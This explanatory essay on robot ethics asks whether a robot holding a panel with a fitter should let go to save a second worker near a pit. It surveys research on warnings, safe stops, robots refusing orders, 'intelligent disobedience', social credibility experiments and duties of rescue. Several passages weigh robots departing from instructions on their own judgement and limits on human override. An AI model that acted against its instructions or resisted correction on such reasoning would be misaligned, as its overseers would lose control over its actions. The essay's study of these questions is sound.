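# When a robot's duty to protect someone conflicts with what its coworker expects

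## The decision a robot faces when someone nearby is in danger

Some robots work alongside people, and a few share a task with a person who depends on them from moment to moment. Such a robot may detect that someone else nearby is about to be harmed by something unrelated to the robot. Its coworker expects it to continue the task, but protecting the other person may mean failing the coworker or, in the worst case, injuring them. Roboticists, philosophers and psychologists have each studied parts of this conflict, but most of their published work concerns robots that refuse an order or give a warning. Very little concerns robots that leave a shared task without being asked.

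### The panel case

A robot and a fitter are holding a heavy panel in place, and the fitter has said "hold it". Behind the fitter, a second worker is stepping backwards towards an open pit and is about four seconds from the edge. If the robot lets go, the panel may fall on the fitter.

The case is invented, but the job is fairly ordinary. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) gives a very simple example of shared work in which a robot picks an object off a conveyor belt and holds it while a person works on it.

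The fitter is the robot's coworker, the person who shares its current task and relies on it to continue. The second worker is the person at risk, someone near a danger that the robot did not create. In other cases, one person is both. The fitter has a social expectation, which is what they count on the robot to do. Here it comes from an instruction and a joint task, but in other cases it may come from the robot's role or from ordinary courtesy. Norms are moral, legal or social rules about what an agent must, may or must not do, and more than one applies to the robot at this moment.

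For home robots, the conflict is often between manners and safety. Menon and Holthaus, in *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?*, define a robot's social credibility as a measure of how well it obeys the social norms of its environment, such as not interrupting a conversation or not following an adult into the bathroom. A home robot that breaks such a norm to report a fire annoys someone. Holding the panel, however, is a safety-critical action, meaning that whether the robot does it can decide whether somebody is seriously injured. By holding the panel as the fitter expects, the robot also protects the fitter.

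### Four options

| Option | What the robot does | The fitter | The second worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on | Holds the panel and gives no signal | Safe from the panel | Falls, unless someone notices in time |
| Warn | Holds the panel and calls out or sounds an alarm | Safe from the panel | Safe if a person reacts in time |
| Stop safely | Secures the panel or sets it down, then lets go | Safe if the manoeuvre goes well | In danger until the robot has finished |
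| Leave and intervene | Lets go at once and blocks the way to the pit | The panel may fall on them | Safe if the robot arrives in time and does no harm itself |

A warning is the obvious thing to try, because the robot can give it while still holding up the panel. But a warning only works if a human acts on it. Menon and Holthaus give the example of a robot that tells its user the oven is still on, which only partly reduces the risk of fire because the user must still switch the oven off. On a building site, the second worker has to hear the call, understand it and stop walking, all within four seconds. There is a little evidence on such warnings. In *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance*, Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian (2019) had a robot interrupt people at a puzzle to alert them to a hazard. People tended to act more readily when the robot was socially credible,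 though the researchers call the study preliminary and the trend only indicative. A robot might also warn people by where it looks. Eder and colleagues suggest that people would expect a robot with a head and eyes to look towards a source of danger, and otherwise at the shared task. A fitter who saw the robot's head turn from the panel to the pit might look round.

Stopping safely is different from a protective stop, an automatic halt that keeps people safe from the robot. If the robot freezes while gripping the panel, it helps the second worker no more than if it had carried on. If the halt cuts power to the joints, the fitter is safe only as long as brakes hold the arms up. Menon and Holthaus describe a care robot, the Care-O-bot 4, with switches that remove motor torque when its laser scanners detect an obstacle or when someone presses an emergency button. They also count whatever the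 robot is carrying as a hazard, since a failed arm may stick in an unpredictable position and spill a hot drink on the user. To stop safely with a panel, the robot has to reach a state in which nobody depends on its grip, for instance with the panel resting on a trestle. If that takes six seconds, the second worker reaches the edge first. If the robot had ten seconds, stopping safely would probably be the best of the four options, especially as the robot can call out while it lowers the panel.

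*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes the closest real experiment to leaving and intervening. The robot simulated each of its possible next actions and scored the result for itself and for a nearby human, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In the paper's worked example, both are heading for a hole. If the robot stands still or turns away, it scores 0 and the human scores 10. If it drives straight on, both fall in and score 10. If it steers into the human's path, they collide at low speed and each scores 4. When the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action with the least unsafe outcome for the human, which in this example is the collision.

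The researchers then tested this on small wheeled robots. A second robot stood in for the human, and there was a virtual hole that it could not sense. The first robot left its route to head off the stand-in, then continued to its goal, and it succeeded in every run. It repeated its simulation every half second, which would allow about eight rounds in the four seconds of the panel case. The robot had a lot of help, though, because an external tracking system located the robots, a laptop ran the simulations, and the researchers had programmed in the hole's position.

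It also carried nothing, and nobody relied on it, so it only had to take a detour to make the rescue. When a fitter is also present, the rule gives no clear answer. Letting go of the panel scores better for the second worker but worse for the fitter, holding on does the reverse, and the rule has no way to weigh one human against another. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a similar robot, whose controller ranks possible interceptions by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction, so a robot holding the panel could break it by letting go or by holding on.

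Winfield's group tried a version with two stand-ins heading for the hole and deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between them. *On internal models part 2*, a blog post on the work (Winfield, 2014), reports 33 runs. The robot saved one of the two in 16 runs and both in 3. In the other 14 it had time to save one but saved neither, because it started towards the first and lost too much time switching to the second. Similarly, a robot that half lowers a panel, sets off for the pit and then turns back could hurt both people.

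### Refusing an order and leaving a task

Writers on robot safety often discuss the panel robot's problem together with two others that look like it.

In one case the robot itself is the danger, and most machine safety deals with this case. Eder and colleagues list the usual safeguards: limits on speed, a minimum distance from people, and sensors that detect contact and trigger protective measures. When a person comes too near, the robot slows down or halts, which reduces the danger because the danger comes from its motion. Halting does not reduce the danger from a pit.

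In the other, a person orders the robot to do something harmful. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, gives two examples in Scientific American's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*: someone tells a kitchen robot to lift a knife and walk forward while it stands behind a chef, and someone tells a robot car to reverse while a dog sleeps in the driveway. His laboratory's robot has a general rule that it may refuse an instructed action if performing it could cause harm. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, likewise limit non-compliance to refusing an explicit command, and want the machine to give reasons for every refusal.

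Scheutz's rule does not help the panel robot. The instruction was to hold the panel, and holding it harms nobody; the danger comes from the pit. One could stretch "cause harm" to include harm the robot can't prevent while holding the panel. The rule would then permit the robot to let go without specifying what it should do next, and letting go is the only act in the case that could injure the fitter.

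Leaving a harmless task to prevent harm from another source is harder than refusing an order. An order gives the robot a definite moment to run its checks and a definite action to check. No order mentions the second worker, so the robot has to watch something other than its task and come up with the rescue itself. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, propose a separate software module that adds alternatives the ordinary controller might never generate. In their example, a factory robot always considers whether to stop a person who is approaching dangerous equipment. Other parts of the design predict and score the alternatives, and can interrupt what the robot is doing.

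The other reason is that the action can injure the coworker. A robot that refuses to walk forward with the knife can safely stay where it is. The panel robot has no safe option, because the second worker may fall if it stays and the panel may fall if it leaves.

Examples of leaving appear in the literature, usually without that second feature. In one of the ten cases Slavkovik and colleagues work through, a nurse robot passes over a patient's request for water because another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. The first patient only has to wait for the water. In *The Moral Beauty of a Disobedient Robot*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), Scheutz describes a car waiting at a red light with no cross traffic while another car comes up behind too fast to stop. A human driver would run the light, but no autonomous car at the time could break the law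 on purpose to escape. Running the light would be an unrequested action against an outside danger, but it would put nobody else at risk. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, imagines a warehouse robot that breaks out of its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. Mirsky treats this as an advanced form of intelligent disobedience, which means deliberately departing from an instruction in order to prevent harm, as a guide dog does at an unsafe crossing. Mirsky adds that current systems do not commonly show disobedience at that level.

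Most tests of current AI models also offer no response beyond refusal. *GuardianBench* (2026) gives a model an image and an instruction, and the model must either execute or refuse before anything moves. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives more options to vision-language models, which take in images and text and can choose a robot's next step. The model may proceed, refuse, ask for clarification, proceed under constraints, recover from a failure or escalate to a human. Escalation is the closest to warning, but none of the six options means leaving a sound task to protect a third person. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was correct on the response, the hazard and the handling together in 56.1% of single-image tasks and 61.5% of tasks that showed a sequence of images. These results don't measure how models would handle the panel case, but they show that models often get simpler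 decisions wrong. *HomeSafeBench* (2025) covers dangers to the people around a robot, but the model's only job is to inspect a home for hazards, so attending to them doesn't mean abandoning anyone.

### What changes the answer

Suppose the fitter has also seen the second worker. The fitter may step clear and tell the robot to go, and then no longer expects it to hold the panel and is mostly out of danger from it. Or the fitter may look round and say "hold it" again. The fitter first said this without knowing about the pit, but is now judging from the same facts the robot has, and perhaps better ones. The robot might then owe the fitter deference, which means letting a human's judgement settle what it does even where its own estimate differs. If the robot has already begun to lower the panel, the repeated order is an override, a command that forces it to act against its own choice.

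Slavkovik and colleagues give a reason to limit that power. They hold that people who give commands should be able to accept risks to themselves, but that nearby workers cannot consent in the same way, so a user should not be able to override a refusal that protects those workers. By that reasoning, the fitter cannot accept the risk of the pit on the second worker's behalf. But the argument only partly applies here, because the fitter has not consented to the risk of a falling panel either.

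If the robot were standing beside the fitter with empty hands instead of holding the panel, it could stop its task at once without risk, and the case would be very similar to Winfield's experiment. The fitter would lose a few seconds of help. The robot might have misread the scene, or it might knock into the second worker and cause harm itself. It should go to the second worker unless shouting a warning would be enough.

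The third change is to the person at risk. Suppose the second worker is a trained rigger, who moves heavy loads for a living and knows the pit is there. On the robot's cameras, the rigger's steps may look exactly like those of someone who doesn't know about the pit. Vanderelst and Winfield's robot predicted people's movements by extending their current path, and that method would always predict that the rigger will walk into the pit. They would like robots to infer what a person is trying to do as well, but admit that building a general and reliable model of human behaviour is a daunting challenge. If the robot drops the panel and the rigger was always going to stop at the edge, the fitter suffers the consequences of a false alarm. Calling out would have caused only a moment's irritation. Still, a rigger who knows about the pit can misjudge how close it is, so the robot has a reason to lower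 its estimate of the danger but not to ignore it.

Anyone who wants to say what the robot should do has to answer these questions:

- What may the fitter count on after saying "hold it", and what does it cost to break that expectation?
- Does the robot have any duty to protect the second worker from a pit it did not dig?
- How sure must it be that the second worker is about to fall?
- If it has duties to both people, how can a designer rank them?
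- When should it leave the decision to the fitter or to another human?
- How will people judge its choice, and does an explanation change their minds?
- What do machine-safety rules allow it to do, and who is responsible if someone gets hurt?
- What should designers build?

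## What a coworker expects of a robot, and what it costs to break the expectation

The instruction, the robot's role, the joint task and ordinary courtesy each give the fitter some claim on the robot, but some of these claims are much stronger than others.

### Four sources of expectation

The fitter's instruction is the easiest to identify. It matters because people can only plan work around a robot that does what they tell it. But the fitter didn't know about the second worker when giving the instruction, and someone who tells a human helper to "hold it" normally means "hold it unless something serious comes up". So the instruction gives the fitter a real but limited claim.

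The robot's role would create an expectation even if nobody had spoken. The robot is there to hold panels, so the fitter can assume it will hold this one. But people on a building site also expect anyone there to shout when somebody is about to fall, and the second worker might count on a robot with cameras to do the same. The role therefore doesn't entitle the fitter to the robot's silence, though it does give them some claim to have the robot stay where it is, since nobody assigned it to rescue work.

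Only the joint task makes the fitter physically dependent on the robot, because they have positioned their body on the assumption that it is bearing part of the weight. If the fitter shouts "go!" while still underneath, that cancels the instruction, and they can hardly complain afterwards about the robot's role or manners, but the panel still falls on them. Their dependence gives them a claim not to be badly hurt, which is the same kind of claim the second worker has.

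Courtesy gives a coworker the weakest claim on a robot, though people do care about it. In *Supportive Actions for Manipulation in Human-Robot Coworker Teams*, Bansal, Newbury and colleagues (2020) seated 18 people, one at a time, across a table from a robot arm. Each had to collect blocks of their own colour. In one mode the arm only collected its own blocks, and in the other it sometimes moved one of the person's blocks towards them first to avoid a clash later. People rated the considerate arm as the better coworker although it took longer to finish. In a simulation of the harder layout, the considerate mode cut average safety stops from 7.3 to 2.4 and lengthened the task from 15.9 to 18.6 seconds. But nobody was in danger, and the person and the arm had separate tasks. Courtesy might affect how the panel robot calls out, but it doesn't justify keeping quiet.

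If the panel were resting on a trestle, the instruction, the role and courtesy would still apply, but the main harm in leaving would be to the fitter's willingness to rely on the robot later. The rest of this section is mostly about that harm, because it is the one researchers have studied.

### How factory workers treated a robot coworker

Sauppé and Mutlu (2015), in *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings*, studied whether workers have social expectations of an industrial robot. They visited three manufacturing sites in the United States that had each owned a Baxter for four to eight months. Baxter is a two-armed robot, mounted at about human height, with a screen that shows a pair of eyes. At one company it bagged medical cups, and at another it loaded plastic tubes into a machine. At the third, a furniture maker, staff had taken it off the line to retrain it.

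Sauppé spent four days at the first company, two at the second and one at the third, watching the work and interviewing 17 people for about half an hour each. The researchers then used grounded theory, labelling events in the notes and transcripts and building themes from the labels instead of testing a hypothesis. A second researcher labelled a tenth of the material and agreed with the first on 82% of it.

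The operators, who worked beside the robot, called it a "work partner" or a "friend". One wrote on her time sheet that Baxter "was not a team player today". When the robot kept failing, she got frustrated because neither of them was meeting their numbers, and she sometimes wondered whether it was failing on purpose. Maintenance staff and managers mostly saw it as another piece of equipment. Sauppé and Mutlu suggest this was partly because they had seen how far the robot fell short of its early demonstrations.

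Operators also learned to read the robot. Many couldn't see it from where they stood, or couldn't spare the attention, so they listened. One said that if it had been quiet for too long, she knew something was wrong. The eyes on the screen, which had no cameras behind them, followed the path of the arms and helped new employees anticipate where the arms would go next. The face could also look confused or sad, and it could look surprised when a person entered the robot's workspace.

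In the panel case, a fitter who has worked with the robot for months has probably stopped watching it, so a sudden release would catch them unprepared. But they may notice a change in its sound or gaze sooner than a stranger would. Sauppé and Mutlu also warn that a sociable design can create false expectations that put workers at risk.

Only three of the study's 17 interviewees were operators, and the most colourful remarks come from one of them. Baxter's humanlike shape may have encouraged some of the attachment. The operators refilled hoppers and carried away finished goods, so none of them relied on Baxter to hold up a load. The study shows that people can have social expectations of a factory robot, but it offers little evidence about physical dependence and none about a robot that leaves to help someone else. *Robots as a Place for Socializing* (2022) later covered the wider social life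 around such robots in manufacturing companies, beyond the operator.

### Should the working relationship count?

If people treat a robot as a partner, a broken expectation might harm the partnership as well as the task. Wilson, Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Relational Enhancement* (2016) that designers should consider the working relationship in its own right. They propose judging a human-robot team on efficiency, solidarity and prosocial concern. Solidarity is the team's shared understanding of the work and its members' consideration for each other. Prosocial concern is attention to people outside the team whom the work affects.

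In one example, a robot called Walter and a man called Oscar are clearing balls from a football field before another team arrives. Walter collects the white balls and Oscar the orange ones. Walter finishes first and notices an orange ball nearby. Picking it up would save time, but it might make Oscar feel incompetent, or Oscar might know that the orange balls need careful handling. If Walter asks first, the team loses a moment, but Oscar learns that Walter will probably ask next time too. This helps later in riskier work, because people can station a robot beside something it must not touch if they are confident that it won't stray from its task without permission.

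This is a serious argument for keeping hold of the panel. No fitter on the site can safely work under anything the robot holds without being able to predict whether it will stay. Its reliability therefore protects people, even if it looks like mere obedience in the moment.

Wilson and colleagues give three social norms for Walter. Walter should ask before helping. It may help without asking if it is Oscar's subordinate and the job is trivial and low-risk. And it should act if that frees the field in time for the next team. All three norms apply only when the robot has no other immediate task, so none of them covers a robot holding a panel. Asking permission also takes time. If Oscar doesn't answer, Walter asks again, but the panel robot might have time to ask only once before the second worker reached the pit.

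The three researchers say that a team should re-examine the demands of the relationship when they interfere with safety or health, as in an urgent clean-up of a toxic spill. They also ask whether a repair robot with a human colleague should leave its task when a toddler comes into the road, and whether it should let the colleague decide. They don't answer either question, and at the time of writing they had not implemented their approaches based on norms and mental simulation.

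### Social credibility and the disengagement threshold

Menon and Holthaus claim that a home robot that breaks social norms may become worse at keeping people safe, because it relies on them to act on its warnings.

A robot's social credibility depends partly on its design and partly on how it adapts. A designer can program some norms in advance, but the robot also has to adjust as circumstances change. For example, it should stop following a child into the bedroom once the child has grown up. Interruptions also affect its credibility, as do its distance from people, its response to feedback, the trust it inspires and how clearly it conveys what it can do.

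A robot loses credibility when it behaves badly by these standards. People in an earlier study said reminders became irritating when the robot repeated them often, used a mechanical voice or interrupted at a bad moment. Later good behaviour can restore the robot's credibility.

When a robot loses enough credibility, the user starts to disengage. People hesitate to switch off a robot that seems intelligent, but not one that seems like an annoying appliance. They may also leave it on and ignore it, or respond to an unexpected alarm by trying to "fix" the robot instead of dealing with the hazard. The disengagement threshold is Menon and Holthaus's term for the point at which lost credibility puts the user's engagement at risk, including engagement with future safety warnings.

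A robot close to the threshold should become less intrusive. It can approach more slowly, lower its volume, show a message on a screen or wait for the user to speak first. It can also postpone routine business such as offering a drink. An urgent safety alert may still justify a rude interruption. To decide what to do and when, Menon and Holthaus propose a scheduler that considers at least these four things:

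- the estimated risk if the robot doesn't carry out the behaviour
- the credibility it would probably lose by carrying it out
- its current credibility compared with the disengagement threshold
- the importance of its other behaviours

Suppose the user is already fed up with the robot, the oven is on, there is an appointment tomorrow and it is nearly time for tea. On these criteria the robot would report the oven at once, show the appointment on its screen and leave the tea for later. Menon and Holthaus recognise that even a necessary alarm can push credibility below the threshold. The robot therefore has to build up enough credibility in quiet periods to stay above the threshold when it loses some in an emergency.

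The proposal has no formula for combining the four criteria, and nobody has a scale on which to place the threshold. In *How does a robot's social credibility relate to its perceived trustworthiness*, Holthaus (2021) writes that it is not yet entirely clear how to quantify social credibility. He also changes the concept somewhat, defining credible behaviour as whatever people would expect from a human in the same situation. A robot can therefore be impolite or interrupt a conversation and still be credible. A human helper might well abandon a job to save someone's life, so a robot that did the same might lose no credibility under this later definition.

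The scheduler would be little help with the panel anyway, because it trades safety against social engagement, mainly by delaying things that can wait. Both choices with the panel are about safety, and neither can be delayed.

### The Hertfordshire experiment

Menon and Holthaus based the idea of disengagement largely on other machines. Drivers, for instance, wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed warning even though they agreed it was useful. The experiment at the University of Hertfordshire was a first attempt to test the idea with a robot.

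Holthaus and colleagues invited 30 people, one at a time, to a four-bedroom house the university uses for robot research. Each participant sat at a table and solved as many Sudoku puzzles as possible. A wheeled robot with an arm patrolled the house and interrupted four times to report that the oven was on, that some power plugs were on, that some were still on, and that a second robot, a Pepper, was overheating in a bedroom. Participants knew they were free to ignore it.

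Half of the participants were meant to get a polite robot and half a norm-breaking one. The polite robot greeted people from a suitable distance, kept clear of them when passing, approached from the front with its head up and said "Excuse me?" The norm-breaking robot greeted them from too far away, passed too close, came up from behind with its head down and said "Hey!" Both robots gave the warning in the same words.

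Menon's *An Experiment Demonstrating the Link between Social Credibility and Safety* gives the response rates for three of the four warnings. The head counts in brackets are reconstructed.

| Warning | Polite robot | Norm-breaking robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oven left on | 79% (11 of 14) | 50% (8 of 16) |
| Plugs, second warning | 71% (10 of 14) | 31% (5 of 16) |
| Pepper overheating | 79% (11 of 14) | 56% (9 of 16) |

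In both accounts of the experiment, each group has 15 people, but 79% is not a possible share of 15. All six percentages fit groups of 14 and 16, so perhaps one participant ended up with the other robot. With those group sizes, if manners made no difference, a gap at least as big as the one for the second plug warning would occur by chance about 7% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). That gap is also the largest of the four, so it is weaker evidence than it would be if it were the only comparison. Holthaus and colleagues report no statistical significance, so they claim only a trend.

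What people did after responding supports the same conclusion. Those who got up for the polite robot almost always dealt with the hazard, but 15% to 20% of participants with the norm-breaking robot only looked at it. Those who did switch off plugs took longer on average than with the polite robot, though not when the robot was a Pepper.

Before the second plug warning, the researchers had used the house's remote controls to turn the plugs back on, so the warning seemed wrong to anyone who had just switched them off. The University of Hertfordshire's *Social credibility and safety of assistive home companions* says that people with the norm-breaking robot were checking whether it was "right", while those with the polite one were more likely to believe it even against their own experience. Believing the robot was useful here because the plugs were on, but it would be a fault if the robot were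 mistaken. Menon and Holthaus themselves treat excessive trust as a safety problem.

Another weakness is that the experiment varied five behaviours at once, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. It is also unclear whether the manipulation worked. Menon writes that the polite group considered their robot much more socially credible, but Holthaus and colleagues found no significant differences. The polite robot scored higher than the other for likeability (3.96 against 3.58) but slightly lower for warmth (2.70 against 2.79).

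The robots also differed in another way that may have affected the result. When a participant did nothing about a warning, the polite robot said nothing, but the norm-breaking robot said "Good." Someone who ignored the oven warning and then heard "Good" could reasonably conclude that the warnings weren't important. This could explain part of the gap for the later warnings even if the norm-breaking robot had lost no credibility, but not the gap for the oven warning, which came first.

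Holthaus and colleagues planned a full study with enough participants to settle the question. No replication seems to have appeared, and the university's project page lists only the two papers from 2019.

### Does breaking an expectation make the next warning less effective?

Someone might use this work to argue that the panel robot should stay where it is. Leaving breaks the fitter's expectation, which lowers the robot's credibility, so the fitter ignores its next warning and somebody gets hurt. This argument works only if a justified departure damages credibility and low credibility makes people ignore warnings.

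The evidence that credibility affects compliance is mixed. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews earlier research and reports that neither a robot's credibility nor its use of a playful rather than factual tone affected compliance. But people did comply more when the tone matched the seriousness of the task. *A Matter of Height* (2025) cites a 2016 experiment in which people were more willing to donate when the robot asking them followed human norms of gaze and facial expression. It also cites a 2012 experiment by Moshkina in which signs of nervousness and fear in a robot made people evacuate sooner. If that result carries over, an alarmed shout from the panel robot may work better than a courteous warning.

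Doing the task correctly may matter more than being polite. *Understandable Robots* (2022) compared polite and impolite robots that either did their task correctly or made mistakes. The reported percentages fit a group of 19 participants, of whom ten liked the polite, correct robot best and seven preferred the impolite, correct one. For thirteen, the least liked was the polite robot that made mistakes. When both robots were correct, politeness made no detectable difference to the ratings. The Criminal Law Library Blog's *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes* gives a secondhand account of a similar result with a Pepper robot. Its errors made people less willing to accept its recommendations, whether or not it nodded and gestured. However, one of the researchers suggested that people may take an expressive robot's error more personally.

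*Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (2021) concludes from earlier studies that people typically conform to a robot only when they are unsure how to act, and that social norms don't seem to outweigh the effect of this uncertainty. A fitter with their back to the pit can't judge the danger for themselves, so they may well heed a robot whose manners they dislike.

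There is hardly any evidence on whether a justified departure damages a robot's credibility. The norm-breaking robot in Hertfordshire was rude for no reason, so nobody saw it break an expectation in order to help. The fitter, by contrast, could see the pit and the person beside it a few seconds later. The nearest research concerns refusals. Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how robots should respond to unethical commands, with 200 online participants, and their results support replies in proportion to the violation, but the study doesn't show whether a fitter would trust a robot that had walked off to save someone. Carrying on might also damage trust, if the fitter learned that the robot had seen the second worker fall and said nothing.

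Even on pessimistic assumptions, the later harm from lost trust is fairly small compared with a probable death. Suppose the panel is safely on its trestle, and leaving would make the fitter 40 percentage points less likely to act on the robot's future warnings, the largest gap in the Hertfordshire results. The robot would have to meet two or three more dangers as grave as the pit, each avoidable only if the fitter acted, before ignored warnings could be expected to do as much harm as one certain rescue had prevented. Fewer would be enough if the rescue were uncertain. But such dangers are rare, and the robot would have time to regain credibility between them. Lost trust is a stronger objection to a robot that keeps abandoning its work for trivial reasons or false alarms, because its coworkers would learn, rightly, to ignore it.

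Much of the harm from a broken expectation also depends on what the fitter expected. Wilson and colleagues point out that any consistent behaviour builds trust, because people learn to predict it. A site could tell its fitters that the robot will shout as soon as it detects someone in danger, and that it may leave once its load is secure. A robot that then did so would not be breaking its coworker's expectation. But the briefing would not protect a fitter who was still under the panel when the robot let go.

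## Whether a robot ought to protect people from dangers it did not create

Preventing a death may matter far more than keeping the fitter's trust, but that comparison is relevant only if the robot ought to prevent the death. A site manager could argue that the firm brought in the robot to hold panels and that someone else is responsible for the pit. Philosophers have debated for decades whether people have a duty to rescue others from dangers they did not create, usually imagining a rescuer whose hands are free. Very little of their work concerns robots, let alone a robot that would have to abandon a coworker to rescue someone.

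### The argument for a duty to protect

The argument has five premises:

1. Someone is likely to suffer serious harm.
2. The robot can prevent it.
3. Preventing it would cost other people little by comparison.
4. Nobody better placed will act in time.
5. Whoever can prevent serious harm at small cost, when nobody better placed will, ought to do so.

If all five are true, the robot ought to prevent the harm.

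The first four describe the scene, and the fifth is a moral principle. The philosopher Peter Singer gives its best-known defence in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant next to a child's death. On the strong version of his principle, we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The weak version covers only very bad things, and only when preventing them sacrifices nothing morally significant. T. M. Scanlon's rescue principle, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is somewhere in between. On this principle, it is wrong to fail to prevent something very bad if a slight or even moderate sacrifice would have been enough. Scanlon also takes account of what the rescuer has given up in earlier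 rescues, so the demands are not endless.

### Objections to the premises

Someone might object to the first premise because the second worker has chosen to take the risk. *Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a robot may have no responsibility for harm that results from a competent adult's own risky behaviour, because people should be able to make their own decisions. But a person walking backwards towards a pit they haven't noticed has not decided to take that risk. The robot could sometimes signal to find out whether the person knows about the danger. According to Science News Explores' *Teaching robots right from wrong*, one of Winfield's colleagues was working on having a rescuing robot call out or raise an arm to a robot in danger, which would then either stop or reply that it knew what it was doing.

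The second premise is false if the robot can't reach the pit in time, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But the robot may still be able to help in another way. Hutler and colleagues describe a care robot that can't climb stairs and so can't be responsible for preventing an injury on the second floor. If it can perceive the injury, though, it may be responsible for calling the emergency services. Similarly, a panel robot that is too slow to reach the pit can still shout.

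The third premise causes the most trouble in the panel case. The usual objection to principles like Singer's is that they are too demanding for the rescuer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* points out that this objection counts only the burden on the person who has the duty. A robot bears hardly any such burden. Scheutz and Arnold (2016), in *Feats without Heroes*, consider a home robot that would damage its battery by sitting up all night with a depressed owner. They suggest that the damage might matter only insofar as it prevents good that a quick replacement could not do. When the panel robot leaves, though, the burden falls on the fitter. In Singer's example, the rescuer muddies his own clothes, and the principle doesn't obviously allow him to muddy a stranger's.

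Most people would still let a rescuer impose small burdens on others. Few would object if the passer-by grabbed a stranger's umbrella to reach the child. Delaying the fitter's work by a few minutes is a similarly small burden, so the argument succeeds if the robot has empty hands or the panel is on a trestle. Crushing the fitter's legs is a serious harm, so in that case the third premise is false. Singer's principle leads to the same conclusion, since he says a rescuer must not cause anything comparably bad.

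A robot should also try to take the harm of a rescue on itself. In a standard philosophical example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Judith Jarvis Thomson's later view that a bystander who would not divert the trolley onto himself may not divert it onto a stranger. One reply is that morality can't demand such extreme self-sacrifice, but there is still reason to reduce the number of deaths. That reply doesn't apply to a robot, because it has no life to sacrifice. Scheutz and Arnold imagine a robot that removes one of its own limbs to use as a rescue tool. Similarly, a panel robot with arms that lock and detach could leave them supporting the panel while it went to help. This design is fanciful, but engineers can find ways to reduce the harm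 to the fitter well before an emergency.

The fourth premise raises the question of why the robot should act when other people are around. Singer thinks it absurd that he would be less obliged to save the child because other people had also noticed and were doing nothing. But he accepts that what others have done, or can be expected to do, is relevant. The premise is therefore about what other people will do, not what they could do. If someone is already reaching for the second worker's sleeve, the robot should keep hold of the panel. If five people are standing and staring, its reason to act is as strong as if it were alone. In one of Scheutz and Arnold's cases, a frail person falls from a crowded platform onto a subway track two minutes before a train is due. The other passengers only shout. A robot that is out shopping with its user has an ability they lack, and it jumps down and lifts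 the person to safety.

Some people reject the fifth premise because they think our only duty is not to harm others, and that helping is generous but optional. On that view, a man who lets the child drown to keep his clothes clean does nothing wrong, which very few people can accept. Other critics agree that he must save the child but dispute Singer's conclusion that we owe the same help to famine victims far away. Utilitarianism.net's *Study Guide* to his essay lists salience, repeatability and emergencies among the objections. These rest on the differences between a child in plain sight, whom a passer-by might have to rescue once in a lifetime, and distant poverty, which is always there. None of them supports having the robot ignore the pit, because the second worker is also in plain sight and seconds from falling.

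Singer also answers a worry, which he attributes to Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson, that people may stop obeying a moral code that is too demanding, but robots don't get discouraged. Scheutz and Arnold ask whether a robot, which has none of a human's competing desires, could ever go beyond its duty by rescuing someone, as a human hero might. The fifth premise may therefore be easier to accept for robots than for people, if robots can have duties at all.

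### Who bears the duty?

We normally give duties to those who can understand them and fairly be blamed for neglecting them. Probably no current robot qualifies. Science News Explores reports that Winfield calls his own robot an "ethical zombie" because its program compels it to help and it has no idea that it could do otherwise.

One answer is that the robot has the duty in a weaker sense. Hutler and colleagues use the term "robot responsibility" for the range of harms that a robot must avoid causing or, in some cases, prevent. Unlike human responsibility, it doesn't involve blame, apology or repair. Scheutz and Arnold also set aside the question of what kind of agent a robot is and ask which action would be best. Engineers can use both ideas to specify what a robot should do. But if the robot says nothing and the second worker falls, we can't use either idea to identify a person who failed.

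The designer is a more natural candidate. Designers decide, with plenty of time to think, whether a robot will watch for people in danger. One who could easily add a spoken warning but doesn't is a little like the man who walks past the pond. But the designer doesn't know who will be in danger or where, and can't inspect every site. Hutler and colleagues also think that some of the trade-offs are political and that society should settle them through democratic institutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fiona Woollard argues that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to designers and users depends partly on norms and conventions that don't exist yet.

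The third candidate is the employer, who owed both workers care before the robot arrived. Hutler and colleagues propose a Partnership Principle, which says that a person may not work with an autonomous robot unless they know or reasonably believe that it won't violate that person's own moral, ethical or legal obligations. They argue that partners who follow different rules may fail to coordinate, and that people should not use robots to do their "moral dirty work". They defend the principle mainly for healthcare and accept that it may not apply everywhere, for instance when a robot vacuum cleaner bumps someone's toe. The principle extends quite naturally to a building firm. Suppose the firm replaces a human helper, who would have shouted a warning, with a robot that detects the second worker and stays silent. The firm has then used the robot to escape part of its duty.

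In the panel case, the duty to protect is best placed on the employer. The employer's duty covers both workers and doesn't depend on whether robots are moral agents. It also gives the firm a reason to fence the pit, which would do more good than any decision by the robot. This answer is less complete when the person at risk is a member of the public, such as a child who runs into the road beside a repair crew. But the firm's staff would have an ordinary duty to help that child, and it would be strange if the firm could avoid that duty by sending a machine in their place. The designer still has to make a robot that can do what the employer's duty requires. In what follows, "the robot ought to" is therefore shorthand for what its designer and employer ought to make sure it does, which is a separate matter from legal liability.

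### Causing harm and allowing it

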